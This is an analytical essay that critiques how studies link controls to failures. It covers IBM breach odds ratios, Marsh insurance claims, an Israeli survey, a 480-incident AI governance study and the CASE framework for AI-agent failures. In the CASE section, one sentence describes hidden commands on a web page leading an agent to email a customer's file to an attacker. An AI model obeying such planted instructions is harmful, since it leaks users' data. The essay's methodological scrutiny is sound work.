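The odds of lacking the controls are 184 to 16, or 11.5, among companies with an AI breach, and 416 to 384, or 1.08, among the others. The odds ratio is therefore 10.6. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) puts the share of companies with an AI breach at 21% rather than one in five, which raises the ratio slightly, to 10.8.

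This would be a very strong association, but it depends on only about ten of the real 602 companies, those that had an AI breach despite having access controls. Even if Ponemon had drawn the companies at random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 5 to 21.

### Why the ratio is only illustrative

The biggest problem is assuming that the two figures measure the same thing. A company that protects its AI models with passwords alone uses access controls, but may not have proper ones. If it doesn't, it would count as having the control in the 40% figure and as lacking it in the 92% figure. The share of all companies without proper controls is therefore probably above 60%, and the odds ratio falls quickly as that share rises.

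| Share of all companies lacking proper controls | Share among those without an AI breach | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 10.6 |
| 70% | 64.5% | 6.3 |
| 80% | 77% | 3.4 |
| 92% | 92% | 1 |

The 80% row applies if half of the companies with some access controls lacked proper ones. That is plausible. In the 2025 report, IBM says on one page that 63% of organisations had no governance policies to manage AI or detect shadow AI, and on another that 87% had no governance policies or processes to mitigate AI risk. IBM doesn't explain the gap of 24 percentage points between these two similar statements.

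The table could also understate the ratio among companies that use AI. A company that runs no AI models has no access controls on them and can't suffer an attack on them. If the 60% includes such companies, they inflate the share without controls in the group that had no AI breach.

Every company in the study had suffered a breach, so the ratio compares AI breaches with other breaches and bears more on the specificity claim than on the prevention claim. Suppose 1,000 companies have AI access controls, 1,000 don't, and 20 in each group suffer an AI breach. The companies with controls are bigger and attract more attacks of other kinds, so 200 of them suffer some other breach, compared with 50 of the companies without. A survey limited to companies with a breach would find the controls missing in 20 of 40 AI breaches and in only 50 of 250 other breaches. The odds ratio would be 4, even though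 the controls had no effect on AI breaches.

Finally, the interviewees judged their controls after the event. A security chief whose AI system let an intruder in has good reason to conclude that its access controls were not proper, whatever they were. This is a mild form of circular coding, since the breach influences the answer about the control. In the 1,000-company example, suppose that 52% of the 200 companies with an AI breach actually lacked the controls, the same share as among the other companies. Then 104 would have lacked them and 96 would have had them. To reach 92%, 80 of those 96 would have had to judge their controls improper in hindsight. That seems too many for hindsight to explain the whole gap. If the 80% row is nearer the truth, though, 30 out of 46 would be enough.

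### Questionnaires matched to insurance claims

Unlike Ponemon's sample, insurers' and brokers' records include companies that had no incident. Insurers and brokers usually ask a company about its security before selling it cyber insurance, and they later learn whether it made a claim.

The broker Marsh McLennan published a comparison of this kind in 2023, in *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*. It matched companies' answers to its security questionnaire with US claims from November 2020 to November 2021. Claims included notices of events that had caused no insured loss. Over the year, 9.6% of the companies had at least one claim. For each question, Marsh divided the claim rate among companies that answered no by the rate among those that answered yes. This ratio is the relative risk, which Marsh calls "signal strength".

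The last column below is calculated from the other two rather than taken from Marsh. It is the kind of figure that IBM reports.

| Control | Companies with it | Relative risk without it | Share lacking it among companies with a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce secure settings (hardening) | 96% | 5.58 | 19% |
| Managed administrator rights on staff computers | 35% | 2.92 | 84% |
| Advanced security software on devices | 82% | 2.23 | 33% |
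| Seven-day target for patching high-severity flaws | 24% | 2.19 | 87% |

Lacking hardening tools carries a higher relative risk than slow patching, even though the last column makes slow patching look like the worst problem and hardening a minor one. Only 19% of the companies with a claim lacked hardening tools because hardly any company lacked them, while 87% had no seven-day patching target because few companies had one. Lacking that target is associated with about double the risk, but a headline about the 87% would sound much like IBM's.

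Together with the overall claim rate, the ratio of 5.58 for hardening implies that about 45% of the companies without such tools had a claim, against 8% of those with them. Only 4% of the companies lacked the tools, and Marsh gives neither the number of companies nor confidence intervals, so the ratio may depend on a small number of claims. Marsh also doesn't make clear whether each company filled in the questionnaire before its claim.

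Still, the results could have gone against the controls, and a few did. Companies that required multifactor authentication for administrator accounts had more claims than companies that didn't, with a relative risk of 0.85 (here, a ratio above 1 favors the control). The ratio was 0.84 for access to the most sensitive data. Companies that required it for both of these and for remote logins had fewer claims, with a ratio of 1.44. Marsh concludes that the control works only when companies apply it broadly. That may well be right, but the data would also fit a simpler explanation, that companies that do everything on the list are more careful in general. Marsh tested each control separately, without adjusting for the others or for company size.

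Multifactor authentication and managed administrator rights are both access controls, so they give a rough idea of what to expect from access controls on AI. Their ratios of 1.44 and 2.92 are far below 10.6. AI systems may be different, but the gap is another reason to suspect that the wording of IBM's questions inflates the 10.6.

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review by Woods and Seymour, covers 18 studies, 11 of them from industry, that link security measures to real incidents. The insurer Coalition found that companies running software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim. At-Bay, another insurer, recorded claims from 0.19% of companies that ran Microsoft's email software on their own servers and 0.07% of those that used Google's cloud email. Most of these studies only compare companies with and without a measure, so they establish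 an association at best.

The review also found widely different results for multifactor authentication. A Microsoft study of individual accounts found that it cut the risk of compromise by 99%, but in Marsh's data on whole companies it had the weakest effect of the eleven controls the review counted. Woods and Seymour suggest that companies roll it out unevenly, or that Marsh's clients face more capable attackers. They conclude more broadly that how a company implements a control matters more than whether it has one. If so, a yes-or-no record of missing controls will predict poorly even when it is accurate.

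Some questionnaire answers are also becoming less useful as predictors, because a control can't separate safer companies from riskier ones when nearly all of them have it. *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025), in the trade magazine Risk & Insurance, reports that the share of Marsh's companies with a target time for patching critical flaws rose from 53% to 89% in two years. Marsh has since looked at degrees of coverage, and its *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that each extra 25% of computers covered by endpoint detection, software that watches devices for signs of attack, went with a further 10% fall in the likelihood of a breach. A gradient like this is somewhat better evidence than a yes-or-no gap, although careful companies presumably also cover more of their computers.

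The same release contains a clue to how much general carefulness matters. Companies that regularly rehearsed their response to an attack were 13% less likely to suffer a serious cyber event. Rehearsals prepare staff for what happens after a break-in, so one wouldn't expect them to keep attackers out. Marsh thinks planning encourages better security habits across the company. It is at least as likely that companies that already have good habits choose to hold rehearsals.

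Woods and Seymour describe a similar oddity with ransomware, malicious software that locks a company's files until the company pays. Among victims, 69% of those with multifactor authentication paid, compared with 81% of those without it. Multifactor authentication adds a second login step, which doesn't help recover locked files, so the 12-point gap probably reflects other differences between the companies.

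Scanning companies' networks from outside avoids relying on their own answers. Marsh McLennan's *Case study* describes a comparison of 365,000 companies' security ratings from the firm BitSight with their incidents and claims. The association was statistically significant. But scans can only measure what faces the internet, so they would show an unpatched web server but not who inside a company can open its AI model's training data.

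### Why well-protected companies can report more incidents

Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, analysed an official survey of Israeli companies from 2020 and 2021. The survey was compulsory, and 81% of companies replied. The analysis covers the 993 that knew of a government directive on cyber defence. On average they had 15 of the 20 precautions on the survey's list, and 46% had dealt with an attack in the past year. Companies with more precautions reported more attacks.

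Reverse causation can produce this pattern. Suppose 1,000 companies lack a certain control and 100 of them are attacked. Afterwards, 60 of those 100 install the control, as do 90 of the other 900. A survey at the end of the year finds that 40% of the companies with the control had an attack (60 of 150), compared with 5% of those without it (40 of 850). The control seems to multiply the risk by eight, although no company had it when the attacks happened. Studies can avoid this error by establishing when each company installed the control. Gandal and colleagues cite two studies of US hospitals that show why timing matters. Angst and colleagues found that hospitals which invested more in security had more breaches. Kwon and Johnson looked separately at hospitals that invested before any breach, and found that they were less likely to have one later.

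Companies with more controls are often bigger targets. In the Israeli survey, over 80% of large companies with high revenues, a strong internet presence and a high-risk line of business had dealt with an attack, compared with 20% of small companies with little revenue or online presence. The large companies have more to protect and more money to spend on security. *SoK*, a review of research on cyber risk by Woods and Böhme, shows that simple statistics can make security spending, and even installing updates, look harmful. Once researchers account for how exposed a company is and how much attackers want to get in, better security is associated with fewer compromises.

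Differences in detection are a third source of distortion. Suppose monitoring halves break-ins from 20 to 10 per 100 companies. If companies without monitoring notice 8 of their 20 break-ins and companies with it notice 9 of their 10, the monitored companies will report more break-ins despite having half as many. The Israeli survey could have this problem because it asked whether a company had to "handle" an attack, which includes failed attempts that less watchful companies would miss. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Cybersecurity Precautions* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, says that its estimates may therefore understate how much precautions help.

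To avoid reverse causation, Gandal and colleagues used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects a company's incidents only by changing how many precautions it takes. They chose whether the company said it had fully implemented the government directive, which dated from June 2017, well before the attacks in the survey. The 384 companies that reported full implementation averaged 15.8 precautions, and 42% reported an attack. The other 609 averaged 14.7, and 49% reported one. The simplest version of the method divides the 7-percentage-point difference in attacks by the difference of 1.1 precautions, which gives an attack rate about 6 points lower per extra precaution.

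The full model, which also adjusts for company size, industry and internet use, gives similar results. For large companies with high revenues that use cloud services, going from 13 precautions to 18 lowers the estimated probability of an attack from 81% to 58%, or about 5 percentage points per precaution. Among the riskiest companies, having all six of the most basic measures, such as a strong password policy and up-to-date software, lowers the estimated probability from 80% to 42%.

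These numbers depend on the instrument. Gandal and colleagues interpret full implementation as a sign of vigilance, but vigilant companies might also avoid attacks in ways the survey didn't list, such as having staff who are quicker to distrust a strange email. The estimated effect of the precautions would then include the effect of vigilance. The researchers also draw no conclusions about individual precautions, so their study supports the prevention claim for security measures taken together but doesn't test the link between any one control and any one failure type.

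Gaps in detection may also have made the IBM survey's finding too weak. IBM reported that in 2025, 8% of the companies did not know whether their breach had involved an AI security incident, compared with 13% that said it had. A company that doesn't control who uses its AI models is less likely to have records of who did. If many of the unsure companies had suffered an AI breach and lacked access controls, the survey put them in the wrong group.

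## 480 AI incidents checked against the EU AI Act, NIST and the GDPR

IBM's survey relied on what companies said about their own controls. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz and Mumtaz, 2026) looked for similar information in public reports. It used software to search 480 entries from the AI Incident Database for signs that an organisation had followed the EU AI Act, NIST's framework and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Where a company's own monitoring had caught the incident, the software rated 87.5% of incidents at least partly compliant with the AI Act's monitoring rule, compared with 5.3% of all the others. Much of that gap comes from the way the software assigned the ratings.

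### How 1,365 records became 480

Their copy of the database held 1,365 records. They used a text search and then manual review to select incidents from 2020 to 2026 that seemed relevant to the governance of AI systems already in use. This left 1,123, and removing malicious misuse and pure misinformation cut the number to 568. In two more rounds of manual review, they removed scams, impersonation, copyright disputes and other cases "with limited conceptual relevance".

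Most of these exclusions make sense. When a fraudster clones someone's voice, for example, there may be no company whose monitoring is relevant. But relevance is a loose criterion. A reviewer could judge a story relevant to governance because it describes poor oversight, which would bias the sample towards incidents with missing controls. Nothing in the paper suggests that this happened, but it gives no figures for agreement between reviewers, which would help rule it out.

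The software then looked for evidence on nine provisions.

| Provision | Subject, as the study labels it | What the software looked for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 72 | Post-market monitoring | How the incident was detected, plus monitoring keywords |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident reporting | A severity flag, plus evidence of a report |
| NIST, Manage 1 | Monitoring | Evidence of monitoring |
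| NIST, Manage 2 | Risk response | Words about remedies or corrections |
| NIST, Manage 3 | Communication | Words about disclosure or transparency |
| NIST, Manage 4 | Decommissioning | Words about recall, suspension or shutdown |
| NIST, Govern 4 | Accountability | Words about responsibility or investigation |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Automated decisions | Words about human oversight or explanation |
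| GDPR, Articles 33–34 | Breach notification | Words about notifying or reporting |

Post-market monitoring means a provider keeps collecting data on how its system performs once customers are using it. For each provision that applied to an incident, the software assigned one of four ratings: compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or insufficient evidence.

A keyword search takes few resources and gives the same result every time, but it doesn't reliably distinguish who did what. "Investigation" could mean a company's own inquiry or a police inquiry into the company, and "monitoring" could mean oversight of an AI system or an AI product's monitoring of employees. Mumtaz and Mumtaz plan to release their keyword lists with the final version of the paper, so others can't yet check how often such mix-ups occurred. They compare their approach with a 2025 pilot by Nach, who used a language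 model to assess governance in incidents from the same database.

The study of 480 incidents does not report checking the software's ratings against human readers, a step other researchers have found worthwhile. When Popchanovska and colleagues compared their language model with two people, the label for societal impact assessments was one of the harder ones. The model and one of the people disagreed on 13 of the 30 records that at least one of them had given that label. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a similar check on software that decides whether an incident matches a topic. For injuries involving autonomous vehicles, the average kappa was 0.56 between pairs of people and 0.69 between the software and a person. For chatbots, the figures were 0.68 and 0.81. People agreed only moderately on whether a story was about a self-driving car injuring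 someone, so they will probably find it harder to agree on whether a company complied with Article 72.

### The main results

The software rated 370 of the 480 incidents (77.1%) non-compliant with Article 72. Among the incidents to which Article 73 applied, 82.9% had no evidence of a formal report. Continuous monitoring under Manage 1 appeared in 9.4% of incidents, and evidence of a data protection impact assessment in only 0.4%. An organisation does this assessment before a risky use of personal data, to work out what harm the use could do and how to limit it.

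The figure for Manage 4 was much higher. In 57.5% of incidents, there was some sign that the system had been recalled, suspended or withdrawn. Mumtaz and Mumtaz note that this typically happened after the harm and under outside pressure.

Like IBM's 92%, these percentages cover only systems that failed. They can't show whether any of these controls prevents failures without data on how often systems that didn't fail lack the same controls.

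The study also found that 47 incidents (9.8%) were non-compliant under two or more of the three frameworks, and concluded that governance failures are systemic. But some overlap would occur by chance. Because 77.1% of all incidents fail under the AI Act, about 77% of those that fail under another framework would also fail under the AI Act, even if the failures were unrelated. Only a larger overlap would be evidence of a systemic problem, and the paper doesn't compare the overlap it found with the overlap expected by chance.

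### The gap between internal and external detection

The percentages for the monitoring rule imply the following counts.

| Who detected the incident | Compliant or partially compliant | Other ratings | Total | Share compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own monitoring | 21 | 3 | 24 | 87.5% |
| Anyone else, or unknown | 24 | 432 | 456 | 5.3% |
| All incidents | 45 | 435 | 480 | 9.4% |

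The odds of a compliant rating are 21 to 3, or 7, in the first row and 24 to 432, or about 0.056, in the second, so the odds ratio is 126. The rough calculation from IBM's figures gave only 10.6, even though the wording of the questions had probably inflated it. An association this strong is a reason to check how the researchers defined the two things they compared.

The software rated incidents on Article 72 using two clues, one of which was how the incident had been detected. Mumtaz and Mumtaz then grouped the incidents by how they had been detected and compared the ratings. This is circular coding, which means using the same fact that defines the failure or the comparison to decide whether a control was missing. A company whose monitoring catches a fault must have had monitoring. The comparison would show a gap even if monitoring were common among the other companies too.

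Suppose half of the companies behind the 456 other incidents also monitored their systems, and news reports mentioned this in one in ten of those cases. The software would find evidence of monitoring in about 23 of the 456 incidents, or 5%, almost exactly the share it did find. In the other 24 incidents, the detection itself is evidence of monitoring, so the software would find evidence in nearly all of them. Monitoring would seem about twenty times as common in the 24 incidents as in the 456, when it was actually twice as common.

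The coding doesn't fully determine the result, because 3 of the 24 internally detected incidents were not rated compliant. Without the keyword lists and the rule for combining the two clues, we can't tell how much of the gap would remain in a fairer test. It would not be hard to remove the passages about detection from the reports, give the rest to readers who don't know which group each incident belongs to, and ask them whether the company had monitoring in place.

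Mumtaz and Mumtaz applied Fisher's exact test to the comparison and report a p-value below 0.001. The table gives about 3 × 10⁻²¹. The test calculates how often chance would produce a table at least this lopsided if detection and compliance ratings were unrelated. But they were related from the start, because detection was used to determine the rating. The tiny p-value rules out luck as the explanation, and it would be just as small if the coding rule explained the entire gap. Adding more incidents would make the p-value smaller without removing this problem.

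As further support, the study compares incidents by their alignment with NIST's framework. Alignment was moderate or high for 95.8% of the internally detected incidents (23 of 24) and 58.1% of the others (265 of 456). Mumtaz and Mumtaz call the two frameworks independent, but their measures of the frameworks probably aren't independent. Forty-five incidents, or 9.4% of the sample, were rated compliant under Article 72, and the same share had evidence of monitoring under Manage 1. The software most likely counted the same evidence twice under different names.

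The NIST rating also covers responses, disclosure, withdrawal and accountability, which do not depend directly on who detected the incident, so part of this smaller gap could be real. It could also reflect who reported the incident. The public usually learns that a company caught its own failure because the company said so, as Anthropic did when it told the Philadelphia police about its model's false tip. A company's own account tends to include what it did next, so it contains many of the words about corrections and disclosure that the software searched for.

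The second row of the table also has a problem. The text attributes the 456 incidents to journalists, users, researchers, regulators and legal proceedings, but one of the figures shows another group.

| Source of detection | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Journalists and media | 179 |
| Legal action | 87 |
| Unknown | 73 |
| Researchers and auditors | 49 |
| Users | 36 |
| Regulators and governments | 32 |
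| The company's own monitoring | 24 |

The source of detection is unknown for 73 incidents, three times as many as companies are known to have detected themselves. If companies detected all 73 and none was rated compliant, the compliant share of internally detected incidents would fall from 87.5% to 22% (21 of 97), against 6% for the rest (24 of 383). This extreme case is unlikely, but it shows how much the result depends on a group that the text leaves out. The text also claims that outsiders detected 95% of the incidents, but with these 73 unknown, they are known to have detected only 80%.

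Mumtaz and Mumtaz raise several good objections themselves: 24 cases is a small number, and companies with internal monitoring may be better run in general. They add that the database probably misses many problems that companies find and fix quietly, so the 24 may be unusually well governed, but they do not mention the circular coding.

Despite these caveats, the paper uses the 24 incidents as a "natural proxy" for good governance. It proposes a four-phase compliance programme and suggests that this may improve governance outcomes by an order of magnitude. That projection assumes that introducing monitoring would produce the difference seen between the two groups, which the data cannot support. The outcome is also a compliance rating rather than a failure rate, and all 480 systems failed, including the 24 whose monitoring worked.

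### No evidence of a control and evidence of no control

Mumtaz and Mumtaz write in their abstract that 99.6% of incidents lack documented evidence of an impact assessment. In their recommendations, they write "99.6% absent", which turns a finding about news reports into a claim about what companies did.

The GDPR does not require companies to publish their impact assessments. A journalist covering an arrest caused by a faulty face match has little reason to ask for one, and might not get it. Evidence of an assessment appears in 2 of the 480 incidents, but that share depends on both how often companies carried one out and how often reports mention one that exists. Assessments could therefore be rare, or they could be common and seldom reported.

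| Companies that carried out an assessment | Reports that mention an existing assessment | Incidents with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 240 | 0.4% |
| Half | 1 in 120 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 24 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 240 | All | 0.4% |

The "99.6% absent" figure relies on the assumption in the last row, which is the least believable because reporters would have to mention every assessment that exists.

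A report that doesn't mention a control is stronger evidence that the control was missing if such reports usually mention the controls that existed. Suppose that 240 of 480 companies carried out an assessment and that reports mention 2% of those assessments. About 5 reports would mention an assessment and 475 would not. Of those 475 companies, 240 (50.5%) had no assessment, which is barely more than the 50% we would have guessed without reading the reports. Now suppose that the sources are official inquiries, which mention 90% of existing assessments. Only 264 inquiries would not mention one, and 240 of those companies (91%) had no assessment, so an omission from such an inquiry is good evidence that the control was missing.

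AI Incident Database entries are mostly of the first kind. MIT's incident tracker draws on the same reports, and MIT warns users that the reports vary in quality and detail. An entry can be based on a long court judgment or a three-paragraph news item, and a keyword search will find more controls in the judgment.

The 99.6% figure has other weaknesses. The study's coding table has no row for Article 35 of the GDPR, which requires impact assessments, so readers don't know what would have counted as evidence of one. The percentage also appears to be wrongly based on all 480 incidents, although Mumtaz and Mumtaz say the GDPR applies to only 219. The remaining 0.4% matches 2 incidents out of 480, but no whole number out of 219. More than half of the companies counted may therefore have had no duty under the GDPR to carry out an assessment. A later passage gives the figure as 99.8%, and gives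 the share of incidents without monitoring as 94% instead of 90.6%. The paper does not explain these differences.

The software also seems to have treated missing evidence differently under the two EU laws. When it found no evidence of monitoring, it usually rated the incident non-compliant with the AI Act. When it found no evidence about data protection, it usually chose "insufficient evidence", the rating given to 92.2% of the 219 GDPR incidents. Only 4.1% were rated non-compliant with the GDPR, but this doesn't show that companies obey it better than the AI Act. Mumtaz and Mumtaz suggest that the GDPR's fines and regulators support somewhat better compliance, but of the 17 GDPR incidents with a definite rating, 9 were non-compliant and 8 were compliant.

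They answer the general complaint about silence by arguing that the public cannot hold anyone to account for a safeguard that is missing or merely undocumented. That is a reasonable point about accountability, since someone harmed by a system can't use an assessment she can't see. But it does not help with a control-failure mapping, which makes a claim about what happens when the control does not exist.

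### When the EU's duties begin

Articles 72 and 73 of the AI Act did not apply at the time, so no company in the sample could have breached them, even if it was rated "non-compliant with the AI Act".

The AI Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The study's copy of the database held 1,365 records, fewer than the 1,597 in a copy from 27 July 2026, so all 480 incidents came before the Act's general application date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education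 and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law.

Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and reporting, have formally applied since August 2026, because they belong to a separate chapter on post-market monitoring and the amended Article 113, which sets the dates, postpones only sections of the chapter on high-risk systems. But the duties in Articles 72 and 73 concern high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until the later dates.

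Most of the incidents may also involve systems that the articles will never cover. Article 72 applies to providers of high-risk systems, yet the study rates all 480 incidents under it. MIT's tracker uses a language model to sort every incident in the database by the AI Act's risk levels. Those labels would contain errors, but the study could have used them to report a separate figure for high-risk systems.

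The study still has some use despite the dates. A company can monitor its system without a legal duty to do so, and Mumtaz and Mumtaz say that their ratings are no substitute for a legal judgment. Article 72 can be read as a standard of good practice, and one can ask which companies would have met it. But the dates undermine one of their policy conclusions, that binding obligations backed by penalties produce better outcomes than voluntary frameworks, because the AI Act's monitoring rule bound no one in these incidents. NIST's voluntary framework had the best figures of the three, with high alignment in 48.8% of incidents.

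### The study's labels for NIST's framework

The study's names for the five NIST categories do not match NIST's text, a problem specific to the NIST figures.

| Category | Subject in the study | Subject in NIST's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Manage 1 | Monitoring | Prioritising, responding to and managing the risks that Map and Measure have identified |
| Manage 2 | Risk response | Strategies to maximise benefits and minimise negative impacts |
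| Manage 3 | Communication and transparency | Risks and benefits from third parties |
| Manage 4 | Decommissioning | Documenting and regularly monitoring risk treatments, including plans for response, recovery and communication |
| Govern 4 | Accountability | A culture that considers and communicates AI risk |

Manage 2 is a fair match. Manage 3 is the worst match, because it covers matters such as models bought from suppliers and has little to do with telling the public about an incident. NIST puts accountability structures in Govern 2, and monitoring of systems in use in Measure 2.4 and Manage 4.1. Manage 4.1 also mentions decommissioning, but Govern 1.7 is specifically about it. Manage 2.4 covers the means of switching off a misbehaving system.

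The counts may still be useful without the labels. In 9.4% of the incidents there was some public evidence of monitoring, and in 57.5% there was evidence that a system had been withdrawn. But it would be a mistake to cite the 9.4% as the share of organisations that met Manage 1, or to use it to test a mapping that starts from NIST's own categories.

The labels also affect the headline figure for NIST. High alignment depends largely on withdrawals, so a company can score well by pulling a chatbot after a scandal. NIST asks organisations to prepare for this before anything goes wrong, but a withdrawal doesn't show whether the company followed a tested procedure or improvised. Most incidents in the study led to a withdrawal, but 92.7% had no evidence of a response plan, so many of the withdrawals may have been improvised.

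### Non-compliance by type of risk

One result comes close to a test of the specificity claim. Mumtaz and Mumtaz grouped the incidents by risk category, such as discrimination, privacy and security, or safety failures, and found that non-compliance ranged from 60% to about 85% across categories. They use this variation to justify tiered requirements, which are strictest for safety failures and discrimination and least strict for problems in how people interact with AI.

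The non-compliance rates appear to vary widely across categories, from 60% to 85%. The corresponding odds are 1.5 and 5.7, for an odds ratio of 3.8. The categories can serve as failure types, and comparing them requires no base rate. The rates could also have turned out to be similar in every category.

Differences in reporting could produce the same range, though. Suppose half of the companies in every category monitor their systems. If reports on one type of incident mention existing monitoring 80% of the time, the software will find it in 40% of those incidents and rate the other 60% non-compliant. If reports on another type mention it 30% of the time, the software will find it in 15% and rate 85% non-compliant. Some such difference is likely, because an official inquiry into a crash will often describe how the operator supervised the vehicle, whereas an outside researcher who shows that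 a hiring tool is biased may know nothing about the company's internal checks.

Detection causes a similar distortion, because it is part of the Article 72 rating. Companies notice some failures more easily than others. A crash will set off an alarm, but a slight bias against older applicants may only become visible when an outsider compares thousands of decisions. Biases like this would get more non-compliant ratings than crashes even if the companies involved had identical monitoring.

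Interpreting the range also requires the number of incidents in each category. If the category at 60% contained 30 incidents, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 42% to 75%. With several categories, chance alone will always put some distance between the highest and lowest rates, so the gap between them will exaggerate the true variation.

Most of all, a test needs a prediction made in advance. Post-market monitoring could catch almost any kind of fault, so it is unclear which failure type its absence should predict. A sharper test would compare two controls across the same incidents, as researchers have done with aviation accidents. For example, one could predict that impact assessments are missing more often in privacy incidents than in safety failures, and that monitoring is missing more often in safety failures. Some reports may contain less detail about controls in general,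 but that would affect both controls in the same direction, so it could not easily produce opposite patterns. This study's data cannot support such a test because the software found only two impact assessments in the sample.

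## Sixty-two AI agent failures sorted by the control that should have stopped them

In August 2026 three researchers published CASE, a framework for governing AI agents in companies, with predictions they say they made in advance. They sorted 62 agent failures by the layer of control that should have stopped each one, and their main prediction was wrong. They reported this, but then argued that another set of labels in the same data supported their thesis.

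### Four layers of control

The CASE framework is named after the four fields it borrows from: control theory, complex adaptive systems, supervisory cybernetics and engineering operations. Each field supplies one layer of controls.

1. The single-agent layer keeps one agent within bounds, for example with a spending cap that stops an agent stuck in a loop.
2. The interaction layer keeps agents from passing errors to each other, for example by marking where each entry in their shared memory came from.
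3. The oversight layer lets people step in when it matters, for example by requiring a manager to approve large payments.
4. The operations layer governs how a company releases, tracks and withdraws its agents, for example by giving a new version to a few users first.

A central table in CASE maps 36 controls to the failures they prevent. Some entries name a failure that an outsider could observe without knowing about the control, such as runaway loops and unbounded cost for spending caps. Other entries only describe the lack of the control. The table pairs approval gates with "ungated action", and it pairs "mechanisms that exist only on paper" with drills that test whether safeguards work. A company that installs an approval gate has fewer ungated actions even if things go wrong just as often, so no record of failures could refute that pairing.

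The researchers examined how failures divide among the four layers instead of testing the 36 pairs individually.

### The prediction and the result

Each of the 62 incidents involved an AI system that planned several steps and used software tools. Of these, 35 came from the AI Incident Database, 26 from vendors' post-mortems and researchers' disclosures, and one from an MIT collection. The study left out self-driving cars and delivery robots. It counted demonstrated attacks on live products, so some of the incidents may have harmed nobody.

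Every incident got one primary layer, plus a secondary label for any other layer that contributed. The researchers list two predictions about these labels: that a "material share" of the primary labels would fall on the interaction and oversight layers, and that failures would involve layers beyond the single-agent one. They describe both as registered before coding, but they cite no dated registration and don't say how large a share would be material.

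| Layer | Incidents with this primary label | Incidents with this label, primary or secondary |
|---|---|---|
| Single-agent | 52 (84%) | 53 (85%) |
| Interaction | 7 (11%) | 17 (27%) |
| Oversight | 2 (3%) | 43 (69%) |
| Operations | 1 (2%) | 49 (79%) |

The interaction and oversight layers together received 9 of the 62 primary labels (15%, 95% confidence interval 8% to 25%). The researchers marked the first prediction "not supported as stated", which is to their credit because they could have called 15% material.

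The researchers then based their thesis on the secondary labels. Of the 62 incidents, 51 (82%) have at least one secondary label. Of the 52 incidents with a single-agent primary label, 36 also have an oversight label and 43 an operations label. They conclude that a company that strengthens only its individual agents leaves entire classes of failure unaddressed.

### "Would have prevented it"

The coding rule assigns an incident to the single-agent layer if a correctly designed single-agent loop "would have prevented it". The loop is the cycle in which an agent plans, acts and checks the result. Suppose hidden commands on a web page lead an agent to email a customer's file to an attacker. A coder might choose the single-agent layer because tighter permissions would have blocked the email.

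The mapping claims that single-agent controls prevent failures like this one, and the coder used that claim to assign the label. The coder may well be right that permissions would have helped, and accident investigators make such judgements all the time. But if the coder had thought otherwise, the incident would have gone to another layer. The 62 incidents therefore could not have shown that single-agent controls fail to prevent the incidents in their own layer. This coding is circular, like the coding in the study of 480 incidents, except that it relies on the coder's belief about a control rather than on who detected the failure.

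The labels, like the technical causes in the GMF scheme, don't show whether a control was missing. A *correctly designed* loop would have stopped the email whether the company had no filter for hidden commands or had one that failed to catch them.

The oversight rule applies only where a person was in place to oversee the agent but lacked the capacity, understanding or authority to act. It excludes companies that never assigned anyone to review their agent, even though human review is the control they were missing. Readers therefore can't use the labels to work out how often any particular control was missing.

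When several layers could have stopped a failure, the primary label goes to the earliest one. The researchers acknowledge that this rule itself pushes incidents towards the single-agent layer. The size of the effect can be estimated from their counts, assuming every secondary label marks a layer that could have stopped the failure. If the rule had favoured the last layer, the operations layer would have 49 primary labels instead of 1. The single-agent layer would keep only the 8 or 9 incidents with no other label, and its share would fall from 84% to about 14%.

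The failed prediction is weak evidence about where agent failures come from, because the sorting rule gives the single-agent layer priority for every incident. This leaves few incidents to assign to the interaction and oversight layers, whatever role they played.

### How far the coders agreed

Software coded the 363 candidate incidents. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, read the full text on each one twice, using two differently worded versions of the same instructions. It extracted features of the incident, and fixed rules determined the layer from those features. The two passes disagreed on 16 candidates (kappa 0.83). The researchers then gave the first version of the instructions to GPT-5.6-terra, an OpenAI model, which disagreed with Claude on 32 candidates (kappa 0.643).

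The first author settled the disagreements and gave written reasons. Settling the disagreements between the two models added 13 incidents to the original 50. The researchers later removed one incident, which involved a self-driving vehicle.

A model that misreads a story once is likely to misread it again under a reworded prompt. The CASE researchers acknowledge this and describe the 0.83 as a measure of how robust their procedure is, not of independent agreement. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), which uses language models to grade the engineering of AI agents, likewise treats agreement within one model family as evidence of consistency that cannot replace agreement with human raters.

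Their results also suggest that grades depend heavily on the evidence a model is given. When their models judged the same evidence again, 27 of 30 agents got the same grade, but when the evidence changed, only 11 of 22 did. For incidents known mainly from public reports, the choice of article could matter just as much.

CASE had no independent human coding. The first author reviewed the cases where the models disagreed, so an error both models made could go unnoticed.

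Both kappa values mostly measure agreement on which incidents to include, so they provide little evidence of agreement on layers. About five in six of the 363 candidates did not make the final sample, and most disagreements between the two models were about whether a system acted autonomously enough to count as an agent. Even high agreement on the primary layer would be weak evidence of reliable coding. Because 52 of the 62 incidents are in one layer, two coders who assigned labels at random in the published proportions would agree about 72% of the time.

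Agreement on the secondary labels was far worse, with an average Jaccard index of 0.173 between the two models. The index is the number of labels that both models assigned divided by the number that at least one assigned. If one model labels an incident "oversight" and "operations" and the other labels it only "operations", the index is 1/2, or 0.5.

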